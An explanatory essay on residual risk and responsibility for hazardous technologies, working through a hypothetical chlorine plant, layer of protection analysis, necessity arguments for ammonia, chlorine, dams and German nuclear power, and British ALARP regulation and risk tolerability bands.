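# Residual Risk and Engineering Responsibility for Hazardous Technologies, from Nuclear Power to Advanced AI

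## Hazard, risk and what remains after safeguards

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the people in charge of a dangerous technology have applied safeguards. Nuclear reactors, chemical plants, dams and airliners all have elaborate safeguards, but these don't reduce the probability of a fatal accident to zero. Engineers try to estimate the remaining risk and reduce it. Residual risk also raises legal and ethical questions, because the people who would die in an accident are often not the people who chose to build the technology.

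Suppose a plant on the edge of a town stores 30 tonnes of chlorine, a toxic gas used to treat water and make other chemicals. Britain regulates such sites under *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH). *Schedule 1 Dangerous substances* sets the chlorine threshold for the lower tier of duties at 10 tonnes and for the stricter upper tier at 25, so this plant is in the upper tier.

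### Hazard and risk

The chlorine in the tank is a hazard, a source of possible harm, even when every valve is shut. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, made the same distinction in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). It said that hazard lies in a thing's intrinsic properties, while risk is the chance that the thing will harm someone or something that people value.

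A large hazard can pose little or no risk. *Nomenclature for Hazard and Risk Assessment in the Process Industries* (Jones, 1992), a glossary for chemical engineers, compares a store of 10 tonnes of toxic material with a store of 1 tonne. The larger store is the greater hazard because it can spread harmful concentrations further, but it poses no risk of injury if nobody is within range. According to the Cabinet Office's entry in the national risk register, *Accidental large toxic chemical release from an onshore major hazard (COMAH) site*, the harm from such a release would depend on the type and volume of gas, and also on factors outside the tank: the location of the site, the weather, the time of day and how people respond.

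ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, divides the probability of harm further. The two main international standards bodies publish it for people who draft safety standards. It defines the probability of harm by three factors: whether people are exposed, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether they can avoid or limit the harm. For someone to be harmed at the plant, they have to be downwind, a pipe or tank has to leak, and they have to fail to get away or indoors in time. An engineer can intervene at any of these points.

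Some engineers call the plant's risk before any safeguards its inherent risk. The risk that remains after them is its residual risk. ISO/IEC state that all products and systems include hazards and therefore leave some residual risk. They define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and regard the popular understanding of "safe" as protection from every hazard as a mistake. They advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", in case a reader takes the word "safety" as a guarantee. An engineer who calls the chlorine plant safe has therefore judged that the remaining risk, including the risk that it kills someone, is low enough. That judgement depends on values as well as engineering.

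Authorities differ slightly on what "low enough" means. ISO/IEC treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, but HSE distinguishes them. In HSE's usage, a tolerable risk is one that society will live with for the sake of a benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, even if not everyone would agree to bear it. This usage is more useful here because it can describe the position of a neighbour who puts up with the plant but has never consented to it.

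### What people mean by "risk"

Risk has so many definitions that the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), a British regulator, published a lexicon in 2021 to keep its staff from misunderstanding one another. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson sorted the technical uses of the word into five kinds. The smoking examples in the table follow Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), and the other examples are about the plant.

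| Meaning of "risk" | Example from smoking | Example from the plant |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted event that may or may not occur | Lung cancer is a major risk for smokers | A gas release is a risk at this site |
| The cause of such an event | Smoking is the largest health risk in rich countries | The old pipework is a risk |
| The probability of the event | The risk that smoking shortens a smoker's life is as high as 50% | The risk of a large release is 1 in 10,000 a year |
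| The expected harm: probability multiplied by severity | Smoking carries a higher total risk than any other cause that analysts have studied | The risk is 0.005 deaths a year |
| The fact that someone decides with known probabilities | Choosing to smoke is a "decision under risk" | Choosing between two well-tested valves is a "decision under risk" |

Engineers mostly mean either the probability or the expected harm by "risk", and expected harm is the standard sense in professional risk analysis. The figure of 0.005 deaths a year comes from multiplying a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 by 50 deaths. A single number appeals to analysts because it lets them compare unlike things, such as nuclear power and coal, or work out which of two safeguards prevents more deaths for the same money. Mathematicians have calculated expectation values since the 17th century, but according to the Stanford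 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), risk analysts began calling them "risk" with the Reactor Safety Study, an influential American analysis from 1975.

The single number also leaves out information. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing 50 people and a 1 in 200 annual chance of killing one person both come to 0.005 expected deaths a year, but many people would not regard them as the same. Hansson doubts that expected harm captures everything essential about risk. Jones objects on more practical grounds, because the public hears the same plant called "high risk" when people mean that an accident there would be terrible and "low risk" when they mean that one is unlikely. Jones would therefore use the word only for likelihood. Guide 51 takes a middle course, defining risk as a "combination" of probability and severity without requiring that the two be multiplied. General management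 standards take another approach. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that ISO 31000 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as harms.

### Known probabilities and uncertainty

This arithmetic depends on someone knowing the probabilities. Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the chooser knows them and "under uncertainty" when the chooser knows them only roughly or not at all. Hansson argues that, strictly speaking, only textbook cases with fair dice and coins are decisions under risk. In real decisions, people choose to treat an estimate as if they knew it to be correct.

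That simplification is sometimes reasonable. If thousands of valves of one type have been in service for decades, with good records, the plant's engineers can take the failure rate more or less as given. For a new type of valve, they have only an expert's estimate, which they should expect to revise. HSE adds that engineers may also choose the wrong model, a problem that better records would not fix. For example, predicting when a crack will grow through the wall of a pressure vessel requires a model of how cracks grow, and that model may be wrong. HSE also distinguishes uncertainty, where analysts have identified what could go wrong but cannot say how likely it is, from ignorance, where their list is missing something that matters.

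Experts have made mistakes before, and Hansson observes that for a member of the public, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the larger part of the danger. Distrusting an expert's very low risk estimate therefore does not by itself make a resident irrational.

### The order in which to reduce risk

Guide 51 ranks three ways to reduce risk. Designers start with inherently safer design, changing the product or process to remove or reduce the hazard. If that cannot reasonably reduce the risk enough, they add guards and protective devices. Information for users comes last, and ISO/IEC forbid designers to use it as a substitute for the other two.

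At the chlorine plant, the first step is to ask whether the site needs chlorine, whether a less toxic chemical would work, and whether the site could store 5 tonnes instead of 30. Protective devices such as gas detectors, shut-off valves and an enclosure around the tank come next, followed by operating instructions, training and warning notices.

The measures are ranked in this order because they fail in different ways. A tank that holds 5 tonnes cannot release 30, whatever anyone does. ISO/IEC note from experience that protection built into the design tends to last, whereas even good guards break down or people defeat them, and users do not always follow instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds another argument, using flammable materials as an example. A factory that has removed every known source of ignition can still burn down through an unforeseen chain of events.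 If it has replaced the flammable material, that chain has nothing to ignite. Inherently safer design therefore gives some protection against accidents nobody foresaw, unlike devices aimed at particular accidents.

The Chernobyl reactor lacked this property. HSE explains that in that type of reactor, cooling water that turned to steam could, under certain conditions, speed up the nuclear reaction, and the extra heat then made more steam. The core itself could therefore amplify a disturbance, and the plant relied on safety systems and operators to contain it. HSE said its inspectors would not have licensed this type of reactor in Britain. More generally, HSE holds that people should first decide whether to have a hazard at all, and it rejects the idea that they may pursue any activity so long as measures exist to control its risks.

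Engineers cannot apply this order mechanically, however, because a measure against one risk can create another, as ISO/IEC warn. A smaller chlorine tank, for example, needs more deliveries, and the hose can leak each time a driver connects it.

### Safety factors and barriers

Some hazard usually remains, and engineers have long used safety factors to deal with it. A safety factor is the ratio of the greatest load a structure can bear to the greatest load its designers expect. Bridge builders commonly use a factor of two or three. Toxicologists have traditionally applied a similar margin to food, setting the highest permitted human dose at one hundredth of the highest dose, per kilogram of body weight, that had no visible ill effect on laboratory animals.

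The other habit is to put several barriers in a row, so that if one fails the next still stands. An early barrier does not justify neglecting a later one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites the *Titanic*, where construction was improved but lifeboats were neglected. Barriers help most when they are independent, so that a single fire or maintenance error cannot disable several at once. Neither habit requires estimating a probability. A tank wall three times as strong as it needs to be gives some protection even against a pressure surge that no analyst considered.

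### A worked example

When engineers want to quantify risk, they often use layer of protection analysis. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) dates the method's spread from a 2001 book. The inputs to the analysis are how often an initiating event occurs and how often each barrier fails when needed.

Suppose the plant's engineers expect a serious leak once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An automatic system should detect the leak and close a valve, and it fails 1 time in 100. If it fails, a separate alarm sounds in the control room and an operator closes a second valve by hand. That fails 1 time in 10. The gas escapes in quantity only if both barriers fail:

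0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per year

The safeguards reduce the expected frequency of a large release from once in ten years to once in 10,000 years. Over a plant's forty-year working life, the probability of a large release is about 1 in 250. A hundred such plants would together have one large release per century, on average.

These inputs are typical. The Kenexis training course *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* uses the same values for a pump failure, a good automatic shut-off system and an operator's response to an alarm. The course also requires each barrier to be independent of the others and of the event that started the problem, so the alarm must not rely on the detector that has just failed. The operator's response counts only if someone is always at the alarm panel and has about twenty minutes to act. If a fast leak left only five minutes, the engineers could not count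 that last factor of ten, and the estimate would be once in 1,000 years.

Whether once in 10,000 years is good enough depends on how many people the gas would kill, which the calculation does not include. In a sample table of targets, Kenexis allows an accident that causes a severe injury once in 10,000 years, one that kills a single person once in 100,000, and one that kills several once in a million. By those targets, the plant passes if the worst outcome is a severe injury, but the frequency is ten times too high if one person would die and a hundred times too high if several would. The surroundings alone can make that difference. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* states that identical installations in different places have the same hazard range but different consequences.

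The targets also come from outside the calculation, because a company or regulator chose them. The result does not show whether a cheap extra valve would cut the risk tenfold. This matters in Britain, where the law requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

### Risk to one person and risk to many

Analysts use two measures to translate the frequency of a release into the danger to people. Individual risk is the yearly probability that an accident kills one particular exposed person. Societal risk is the yearly probability of an accident that kills at least a given number of people.

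Suppose the wind blows from the plant towards a certain house a quarter of the time, and the woman who lives there would die in one in five of the releases blown towards it, because she is often out or could escape. Her individual risk is 1/10,000 × 1/4 × 1/5, or 1 in 200,000 a year. Suppose also that the same wind carries the gas over the town, where a release at night, which is half the time, would kill at least 50 people. The societal risk of at least 50 deaths is 1/10,000 × 1/4 × 1/2, or 1 in 80,000 a year. Analysts repeat the calculation for at least 1 death, at least 10, at least 100 and so on, and plot frequency against number of deaths as an F-N curve.

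Neither measure can replace the other. If a builder puts two hundred new houses next to the woman's, her individual risk stays the same while the societal risk rises. Jones notes that societal risk doesn't account for where the victims live, so the curve can look acceptable even when one household downwind bears far more than its share of the risk.

### Who answers for the risk

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 is based on the principle, as HSE describes it, that those who create risks through their work must protect workers and the public from the consequences. The person or organisation with this legal responsibility is called the duty holder. At the chlorine plant, the duty holder is the operating company, even if a contractor fitted the valve.

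For the more dangerous installations, the duty holder must also set out its reasoning in a safety case. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify safety at each stage of an installation's life. The chlorine company might claim that a large release will happen less often than once in 10,000 years. Its argument would rest on the two independent barriers, and its evidence would include test records for the shut-off system and timed drills for the operators. ONR expects a safety case to include its own weak points, such as where the analysis may be too optimistic.

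*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the use of safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, and reports that they have since spread to railways, cars, aviation, medicine and defence. Safety cases can become mere paperwork. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation announced shorter guidance, meant to help duty holders return to documents they use to run a site rather than ones written mainly to satisfy the regulator.

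HSE's *Understanding COMAH* lists the COMAH safety report, which is similar to a safety case, as a duty of top-tier sites only. This company has 30 tonnes of chlorine in its tank, so it must write one. The company argues in the report that the remaining risk is low enough, and the authorities examine the report and can prohibit operation. The woman in the house downwind has neither role, but she lives with a 1 in 200,000 risk whether or not she has any use for the chlorine. Who may decide on her behalf that this risk is acceptable, and on what grounds?

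## The claim that modern societies cannot do without dangerous technologies

People who defend a dangerous installation often start from necessity. A town needs clean water, chlorine makes water clean, and so somebody has to store chlorine. In general form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People in modern societies depend on food, clean water, electricity and transport, and many would die without them.
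2. Supplying these to everyone takes concentrated energy, toxic or reactive substances, or high speeds, all of which are hazards.
3. Substitutes either do not exist or carry risks of their own.
4. Going without also costs lives.
5. A society therefore cannot choose whether to accept risk from dangerous technologies, only how much.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended a version of this claim in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that a society that refuses new risks keeps its old ones and gives up gains in wealth and knowledge that would have made people safer.

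The claim that modern societies cannot do without dangerous technologies is about those technologies as a class. To justify one particular tank, a company has to show that nothing less dangerous would do the same job in that place. Ammonia, chlorine and dams are useful tests because each has brought enormous benefits and killed people.

### Ammonia and fertiliser

Crops need nitrogen in a form they can absorb. Since the early 20th century, factories have supplied it through the Haber-Bosch process, which combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure to make ammonia, a toxic gas. Erisman and colleagues (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimated that the resulting fertiliser fed about 48% of the world's population, or more than three billion people. The estimate assumes the diets and farming methods of the time. Less meat and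 less waste would reduce the number of people who depend on the fertiliser, but probably not by billions.

But ammonium nitrate, a solid fertiliser made from ammonia, can detonate in a fire or when contaminated. Explosions killed more than 500 people at Oppau in Germany in 1921, nearly 600 at Texas City in 1947, about 30 in Toulouse in 2001, 15 in the town of West, Texas, in 2013 and more than 200 in Beirut in 2020. These five explosions killed fewer than 1,500 people in a century. If the choice were between accepting those deaths and losing half the world's food, everyone would accept the deaths.

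Farmers have alternatives to pure ammonium nitrate. Urea, another solid made from ammonia, supplies more of the world's fertilizer nitrogen and does not detonate in ordinary storage. Manufacturers can also dilute ammonium nitrate with limestone, which makes it much harder to set off. These substitutes have drawbacks (urea loses more of its nitrogen to the air in warm weather), and both still require an ammonia plant. The world therefore depends on synthetic ammonia, but it often depends little on any particular stock of ammonium nitrate. The 2,750 tonnes that exploded in Beirut, for example, had sat in a port warehouse for about six years and were not needed for farming.

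### Chlorine and drinking water

Historians of public health disagree about how many lives chlorine has saved. In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, Cutler and Miller (2005) credited filtration and chlorination with nearly half of the fall in mortality in major American cities in the early 20th century. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) examined 25 cities in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* and found that neither measure contributed substantially to the fall in total mortality. Still, hardly anyone disputes that untreated water spreads typhoid and cholera, or that a large city has to disinfect its supply.

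Waterworks can, however, disinfect water without a tank of liquefied chlorine gas. They can use sodium hypochlorite, a strong bleach, which does not form a drifting toxic cloud when it spills, although it gives off chlorine if it mixes with acid. Some works make a weak version on site from salt and electricity. Ultraviolet light also kills microbes, but it leaves nothing in the water to protect it in the pipes, so operators usually add a disinfectant as well.

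Many water and sewage works have already replaced chlorine gas with safer alternatives. The Blue Plains sewage works in Washington, DC, used to store chlorine in railway tank cars. Within months of the attacks of September 2001, its managers replaced the gas with hypochlorite because they feared terrorists would attack the cars. For *Preventing Toxic Terrorism* (2006), Paul Orum surveyed American sites that had removed or reduced such dangers and counted 284, many of them water and sewage works. About half of those that responded had spent less than $100,000. Orum surveyed only sites that had already switched, so his figures show that switching is often cheap, but not what it would cost the remaining sites.

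Some of these changes move the hazard instead of removing it. Chemical plants make most hypochlorite from chlorine, so a town that switches to bleach may be moving the chlorine gas hazard to another town. *Managing Technological Hazards*, a chapter from the 1980s, warned that as industry relocated around the world, hazards would move from places that had learned to cope with them to places without the knowledge or resources to do so. Making hypochlorite on site from salt mostly avoids moving the hazard elsewhere. Water treatment uses only a small share of the world's chlorine, and most of the rest goes into plastics and other chemicals, so the need for clean drinking water does not by itself justify a company keeping 30 tonnes in a tank.

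### Large dams

Dams are harder to replace. Hydropower generates roughly a seventh of the world's electricity, and the World Commission on Dams (2000) estimated in *Dams and Development* that dams supported 12–16% of world food production through irrigation. It also estimated that building them had displaced 40 to 80 million people.

In August 1975 a typhoon stalled over Henan province in China, and the Banqiao dam collapsed along with about 60 others. Estimates of the death toll range from about 26,000 from the flood itself to around 230,000 including the disease and famine that followed. The disaster complicates the argument because Banqiao was built partly to control floods, which had killed huge numbers of Chinese villagers for centuries. Without dams, people downstream would have remained exposed to these floods.

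The need for flood control did not make the deaths at Banqiao unavoidable. The storm brought more rain than the dam's designers had allowed for, and the hydrologist Chen Xing had earlier recommended more sluice gates than the authorities built. Communications failed during the storm, so many people downstream had no warning. Even when a government needs a dam, it can still choose the dam's height and spillways and decide how many people may live below it.

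### What going without costs

The best evidence for the fourth premise, that refusing a hazardous technology can also cause deaths, comes from electricity. In *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (2020, with later updates), Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data compared the main sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, which is roughly the electricity 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

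| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Biomass | 4.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Banqiao accounts for nearly all of the hydropower figure. Without it, hydropower would be about level with wind. The nuclear figure depends on how many deaths are attributed to the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Using the 4,000 eventual cancer deaths projected by a group of United Nations agencies would roughly double the figure, but nuclear power would still be hundreds of times less deadly than coal. Wind and solar power are as safe as nuclear, so the table makes a strong case against coal but does not show that anyone needs reactors. The averages also don't show whether a source can supply power on a still winter night.

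Germany's nuclear phase-out is closer to an experiment. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors at once and the others over the following twelve years. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated what replaced them. Germany was also building wind and solar farms quickly and fuel prices were changing, so simply comparing the years before and after would have been misleading. Instead, they trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2017, including electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and the characteristics of each power plant. The model predicted every plant's output with and without the closures, and they took the difference as the effect of the phase-out.

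The closures removed an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Generation from hard coal rose by 28.5 terawatt-hours and from gas by 8.3, and net imports rose by 10.2. Jarvis and colleagues calculated the extra pollution from each plant's emission rates and converted it into deaths using earlier estimates of the harm from European coal plants. They estimated more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. That is 25 to 30 deaths per extra terawatt-hour of fossil power, close to the figure for coal in the table. They used a value of a statistical life, the sum assigned to preventing one expected death, of $7.9 million, so the deaths account for $8.7 billion of a total annual cost of about $12 billion.

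The death toll is less certain than the direction of the effect. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from air pollution monitors instead of reported emissions, the damage from deaths came to $4.3 billion a year, which implies about 540 deaths. They preferred the higher estimate because the monitor method covered fewer pollutants and counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. Their 2022 journal version, with data up to 2019, puts the total annual cost at €3 billion to €8 billion. Deschenes explained in *Out of phase* that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost power after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

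Other estimates differ more. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) put the total at 5,800 avoidable deaths. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report by the campaign group WePlanet, put it at 19,200. Part of the gap comes from assumptions about what replaced the reactors. WePlanet assigned 98% of the replacement to coal, whereas in the 2020 study hard coal made up a little over half and imports nearly a fifth.

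The closures also removed the risk of a German reactor accident. Jarvis and colleagues valued this and the avoided cost of nuclear waste at a combined $0.2 billion a year, or $2 billion using an assumption ten times as pessimistic. They also asked how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to break even. The phase-out would cost about $250 billion over the 21 years in which it would reduce nuclear output. An accident on the scale of Fukushima might cost $750 billion, so its probability over that period would have to be about one in three. They cite an estimate of a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years across all the world's reactors, of which Germany had less than 4%. Taken at face value, that estimate implies a chance of 1% or less for Germany over the 21 years. Even if the phase-out cost only $3 billion a year, the break-even probability would be about 8%.

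This calculation assumes that the accident probability is roughly right and that no accident can be worse than Fukushima. Critics of nuclear power may reject both assumptions. But the study gives good evidence that closing reactors caused deaths during the period it covers. It compares the reactors with the coal power that replaced them, and Germany had some control over the coal power too. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, in *Health Impacts of Germany's Proposed Coal Power Plant Emissions Limits*, projected that German coal plants would cause 26,000 deaths between 2022 and 2038. Fitting the best available pollution controls to plants that run beyond 2030 would cut that number by 65%. In Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, the energy researcher Mark Delucchi said the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long term,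 once it has stopped using fossil fuels.

### Dependence by choice

Critics of the necessity argument can grant all of this and still object that societies chose many of their dependencies and then entrenched them. By the time anyone asks whether a substitute exists, the plant is running, its customers rely on it and replacing it would be very expensive. The third premise is true only because of those earlier decisions.

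The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz made a similar point from inside industry. On 1 June 1974 a temporary pipe gave way at a plant in Flixborough, England, that made an ingredient of nylon. Tens of tonnes of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped, formed a cloud and exploded, killing 28 people. Much of the discussion afterwards concerned the pipe, but Kletz asked why the plant had held so much cyclohexane, a subject he covered in a 1978 article titled "What you don't have, can't leak". The reactors converted only a small part of the liquid on each pass, so most of it was recirculated. A more efficient reaction would have needed far less cyclohexane in the pipes.

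Kletz developed inherently safer design from this idea. Engineers can store less of a dangerous substance, replace it, use it in a milder form (for example, diluted, or cold instead of under pressure), or simplify the plant so that fewer things can go wrong. The gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984 was methyl isocyanate, an intermediate in making pesticide. The company was storing tens of tonnes of it, but a plant can make the chemical and use it immediately, so even a great need for pesticide did not require that stockpile.

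These options are cheapest while a plant is still being designed. Once engineers have fixed the process, each change costs more. Whole industries can become locked into a design in the same way. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Robin Cowan (1990) argued that reactors cooled by ordinary water became dominant because the US Navy chose them early on for submarines. Government support and accumulated experience then gave them a lead that rival designs could not close, whether or not they were the best design for power stations.

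Dependence on a hazardous technology is real even when it results from lock-in. The Germans who breathed the extra coal smoke after nuclear plants closed could not undo earlier decisions about the grid. But such dependence justifies keeping an existing hazard only for as long as it takes to replace it safely. It does not justify building another plant of the same kind or delaying the search for an alternative.

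### Who has to look for an alternative

American regulators have repeatedly changed their minds about whether companies must assess safer technologies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first required some sites to do so in 2017, dropped the requirement in 2019 and brought back a stronger one in 2024. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in February, would withdraw most of the 2024 requirement.

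The 2024 rule requires sites with the more dangerous processes in oil refining and chemical manufacturing to evaluate safer alternatives. Sites that have had a recent accident, are within a mile of another such site, or use hydrogen fluoride in refining must also assess whether inherently safer options are practicable. They must then adopt at least one passive safeguard, such as a blast wall, or something equally protective. The proposal would cancel all three duties for existing plants. New processes, in any industry, would still need the initial evaluation.

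EPA argues mainly from cost. Putting the safeguards in place would cost about $169 million a year, while accidents at the affected sites cost about $278 million a year between 2014 and 2023. To break even, the safeguards would have to prevent about 60% of that damage, or 75% with the cost of the assessments included, and EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would. It adds that a new process can bring new hazards, and that reportable accidents at registered sites nationwide had already fallen from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. New Jersey has long required similar reviews, but its refineries and chemical plants have zero to two accidents a year, too few for EPA to tell whether the reviews work.

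These figures measure frequent, moderate accidents better than rare disasters. If each of the 662 sites subject to the strictest duties had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a release that killed hundreds of people, a ten-year record would have about an even chance of containing no such release. The monetary totals also leave out some kinds of damage. The accident trend is disputed too. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reported that releases that injured or killed people had risen by nearly 50% in recent years. Both accounts of the trend may be right, since they count different events. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Trump Administration Weakens Safeguards* (2026), objected that the change would endanger workers, first responders and millions of people who live beside the plants.

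Hydrogen fluoride illustrates lock-in. Some refineries use it to make high-octane petrol, and it can kill at 30 parts per million. The EPA accepts that other refineries have successfully used sulphuric acid and newer catalysts instead. The obstacle is the cost of converting an existing unit, and the estimates the EPA found range from $50 million to $900 million. The EPA concludes that owners are best placed to decide whether to switch, but they would have to pay for the conversion, while much of the risk of not converting falls on their neighbours.

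The outcome was still open in mid-2026. *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026) notes that the EPA extended the public comment period to 11 May. Under the 2024 rule, existing sites have until 10 May 2027 to comply.

### Which form of the claim survives

The claim is true of dangerous technologies in general, but not of each one. Nobody knows how to feed eight billion people without making ammonia in bulk, and every large source of electricity causes some deaths. But people can often provide the same service by a safer method, with less hazardous material, or at a better site. An operator who appeals to necessity therefore has to show that no safer option would work in that particular case. If the only obstacle is money already spent, the operator also has to say how long the hazard will remain. The appeal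 is weaker still for a technology that few people yet depend on, so the need for advanced AI is open to dispute in a way that the need for fertiliser is not.

Suppose the chlorine company from the earlier example meets this test because its customers need the chlorine, no other chemical will do, and the company cannot operate with less than 30 tonnes. It has then shown that some risk has to remain, but not that a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year is low enough for the woman downwind, or that the company has done all it reasonably could to reduce it.

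## How regulators justify accepting a remaining risk

British law requires the chlorine company to reduce the risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", without setting a level of risk at which it may stop spending on safety. Regulators have added limits and tests to make that phrase workable. American nuclear regulators and the authorities that certify airliners rely more on numerical goals. All these regulators let companies impose some risk on people who have not agreed to it, so they need to justify saying that the remaining risk is low enough.

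### "Reasonably practicable"

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A miner died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. Mine owners had to make such roadways secure unless that was not reasonably practicable, and the Coal Board argued that it could not prop every roadway in its mines. The court rejected this argument because some roadways were more likely to collapse than others, and the Board had not compared the risk in this one with the cost of propping it.

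Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must, before any accident happens, weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a safeguard only if the two are in "gross disproportion", with "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), published by the nuclear regulator ONR, still quotes this passage.

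The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 extended the duty to employers generally, towards the public as well as their workers. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. According to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors, an operator has to meet the same standard whether or not it can easily afford the safeguards.

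### Three bands of risk

The Edwards test sets no upper limit on risk, so a company could expose its neighbours to a very high risk and still comply if safeguards were expensive enough. HSE set a limit as a matter of policy after Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that it publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE published them in 1988 and revised its reasoning in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992).

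HSE's framework sorts risks into three bands, with boundaries set at levels of individual risk per year. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. A risk in the middle band is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and the company keeps it under review. Risks in the lowest band are broadly acceptable, and inspectors do not normally press for further reductions.

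| | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) based its limit for workers on the most dangerous ordinary jobs. No large group of British workers except fishermen accepted a risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year, though small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. HSE thought it "clear" that the limit for a member of the public should be at least ten times lower for any single large plant. It gave no calculation for the factor of ten, but remarked that the resulting limit, about 1 in 10,000 a year, happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

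Michael Barnes, who led the later inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for risk to the public. HSE adopted this figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations, which could achieve it, and kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general.

The boundary of one in a million a year is roughly a person's chance of being electrocuted at home. HSE reasoned that a risk this small does not worry people or change their behaviour, provided it brings some benefit and someone takes proper precautions. In 2001 HSE added that the risk of dying from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year, so one in a million adds very little.

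HSE also set a limit for accidents with many victims. The risk of an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE took this figure from the case of Canvey Island on the Thames, where industrial installations were clustered near housing. Parliament discussed the risk studies, the companies made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

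The chlorine plant passes both limits. The woman downwind faces a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year, which is one-twentieth of the public limit but five times the broadly acceptable level. An accident that kills at least 50 people has a frequency of 1 in 80,000 a year, one-sixteenth of the Canvey figure. The plant's risk is therefore in the middle band, and the company has to show that the risk is ALARP. HSE observes that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most British industry does much better. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work.

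The framework combines three principles that HSE found inadequate on their own. The first gives everyone a right to a minimum level of protection, but used alone it can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. The second weighs costs against benefits but sets no upper limit on the risk one person may have to bear. The third requires the best available technology everywhere, so a furniture factory would have to be as clean as a pharmaceutical plant. HSE relies mainly on the right to protection for the highest risks and on costs and benefits for lower ones, and it applies technical standards throughout.

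The bands guide regulators but do not replace the legal duty. ONR points out that a risk can be unacceptable even when the operator has done everything reasonably practicable. An operator whose risk is broadly acceptable can still break the law by leaving out a cheap and effective safeguard.

### Good practice and gross disproportion

An inspector who visits the chlorine plant starts by asking whether the company follows relevant good practice, not by doing a calculation. Relevant good practice means the precautions that regulators already accept as satisfying the law in similar circumstances. These can come from approved codes, official guidance, technical standards or established industry practice. A company can meet this standard without following best practice, which ONR says usually goes beyond what the law requires.

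Because good practice is already established, each company doesn't have to work out for itself how thick a tank wall should be. A company may use another method if it achieves the same protection. The operator of an old plant has to compare it with modern standards and should close any gap unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ONR may accept that an upgrade is not worthwhile if the plant is certain to close soon, typically within ten years. For a new kind of installation, existing practice is only a starting point, because nobody has yet established what works.

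Where good practice does not settle the matter, the operator has to compare the cost of a further safeguard with its benefit. The courts have never said how far the cost must exceed the benefit for the disproportion to be "gross". ONR starts from evidence that John Locke, a former head of HSE, gave to the Sizewell B inquiry. He suggested that a company should spend up to three times the benefit to protect workers. To protect the public, he suggested spending about twice the benefit when the risk is low and about ten times when it is high.

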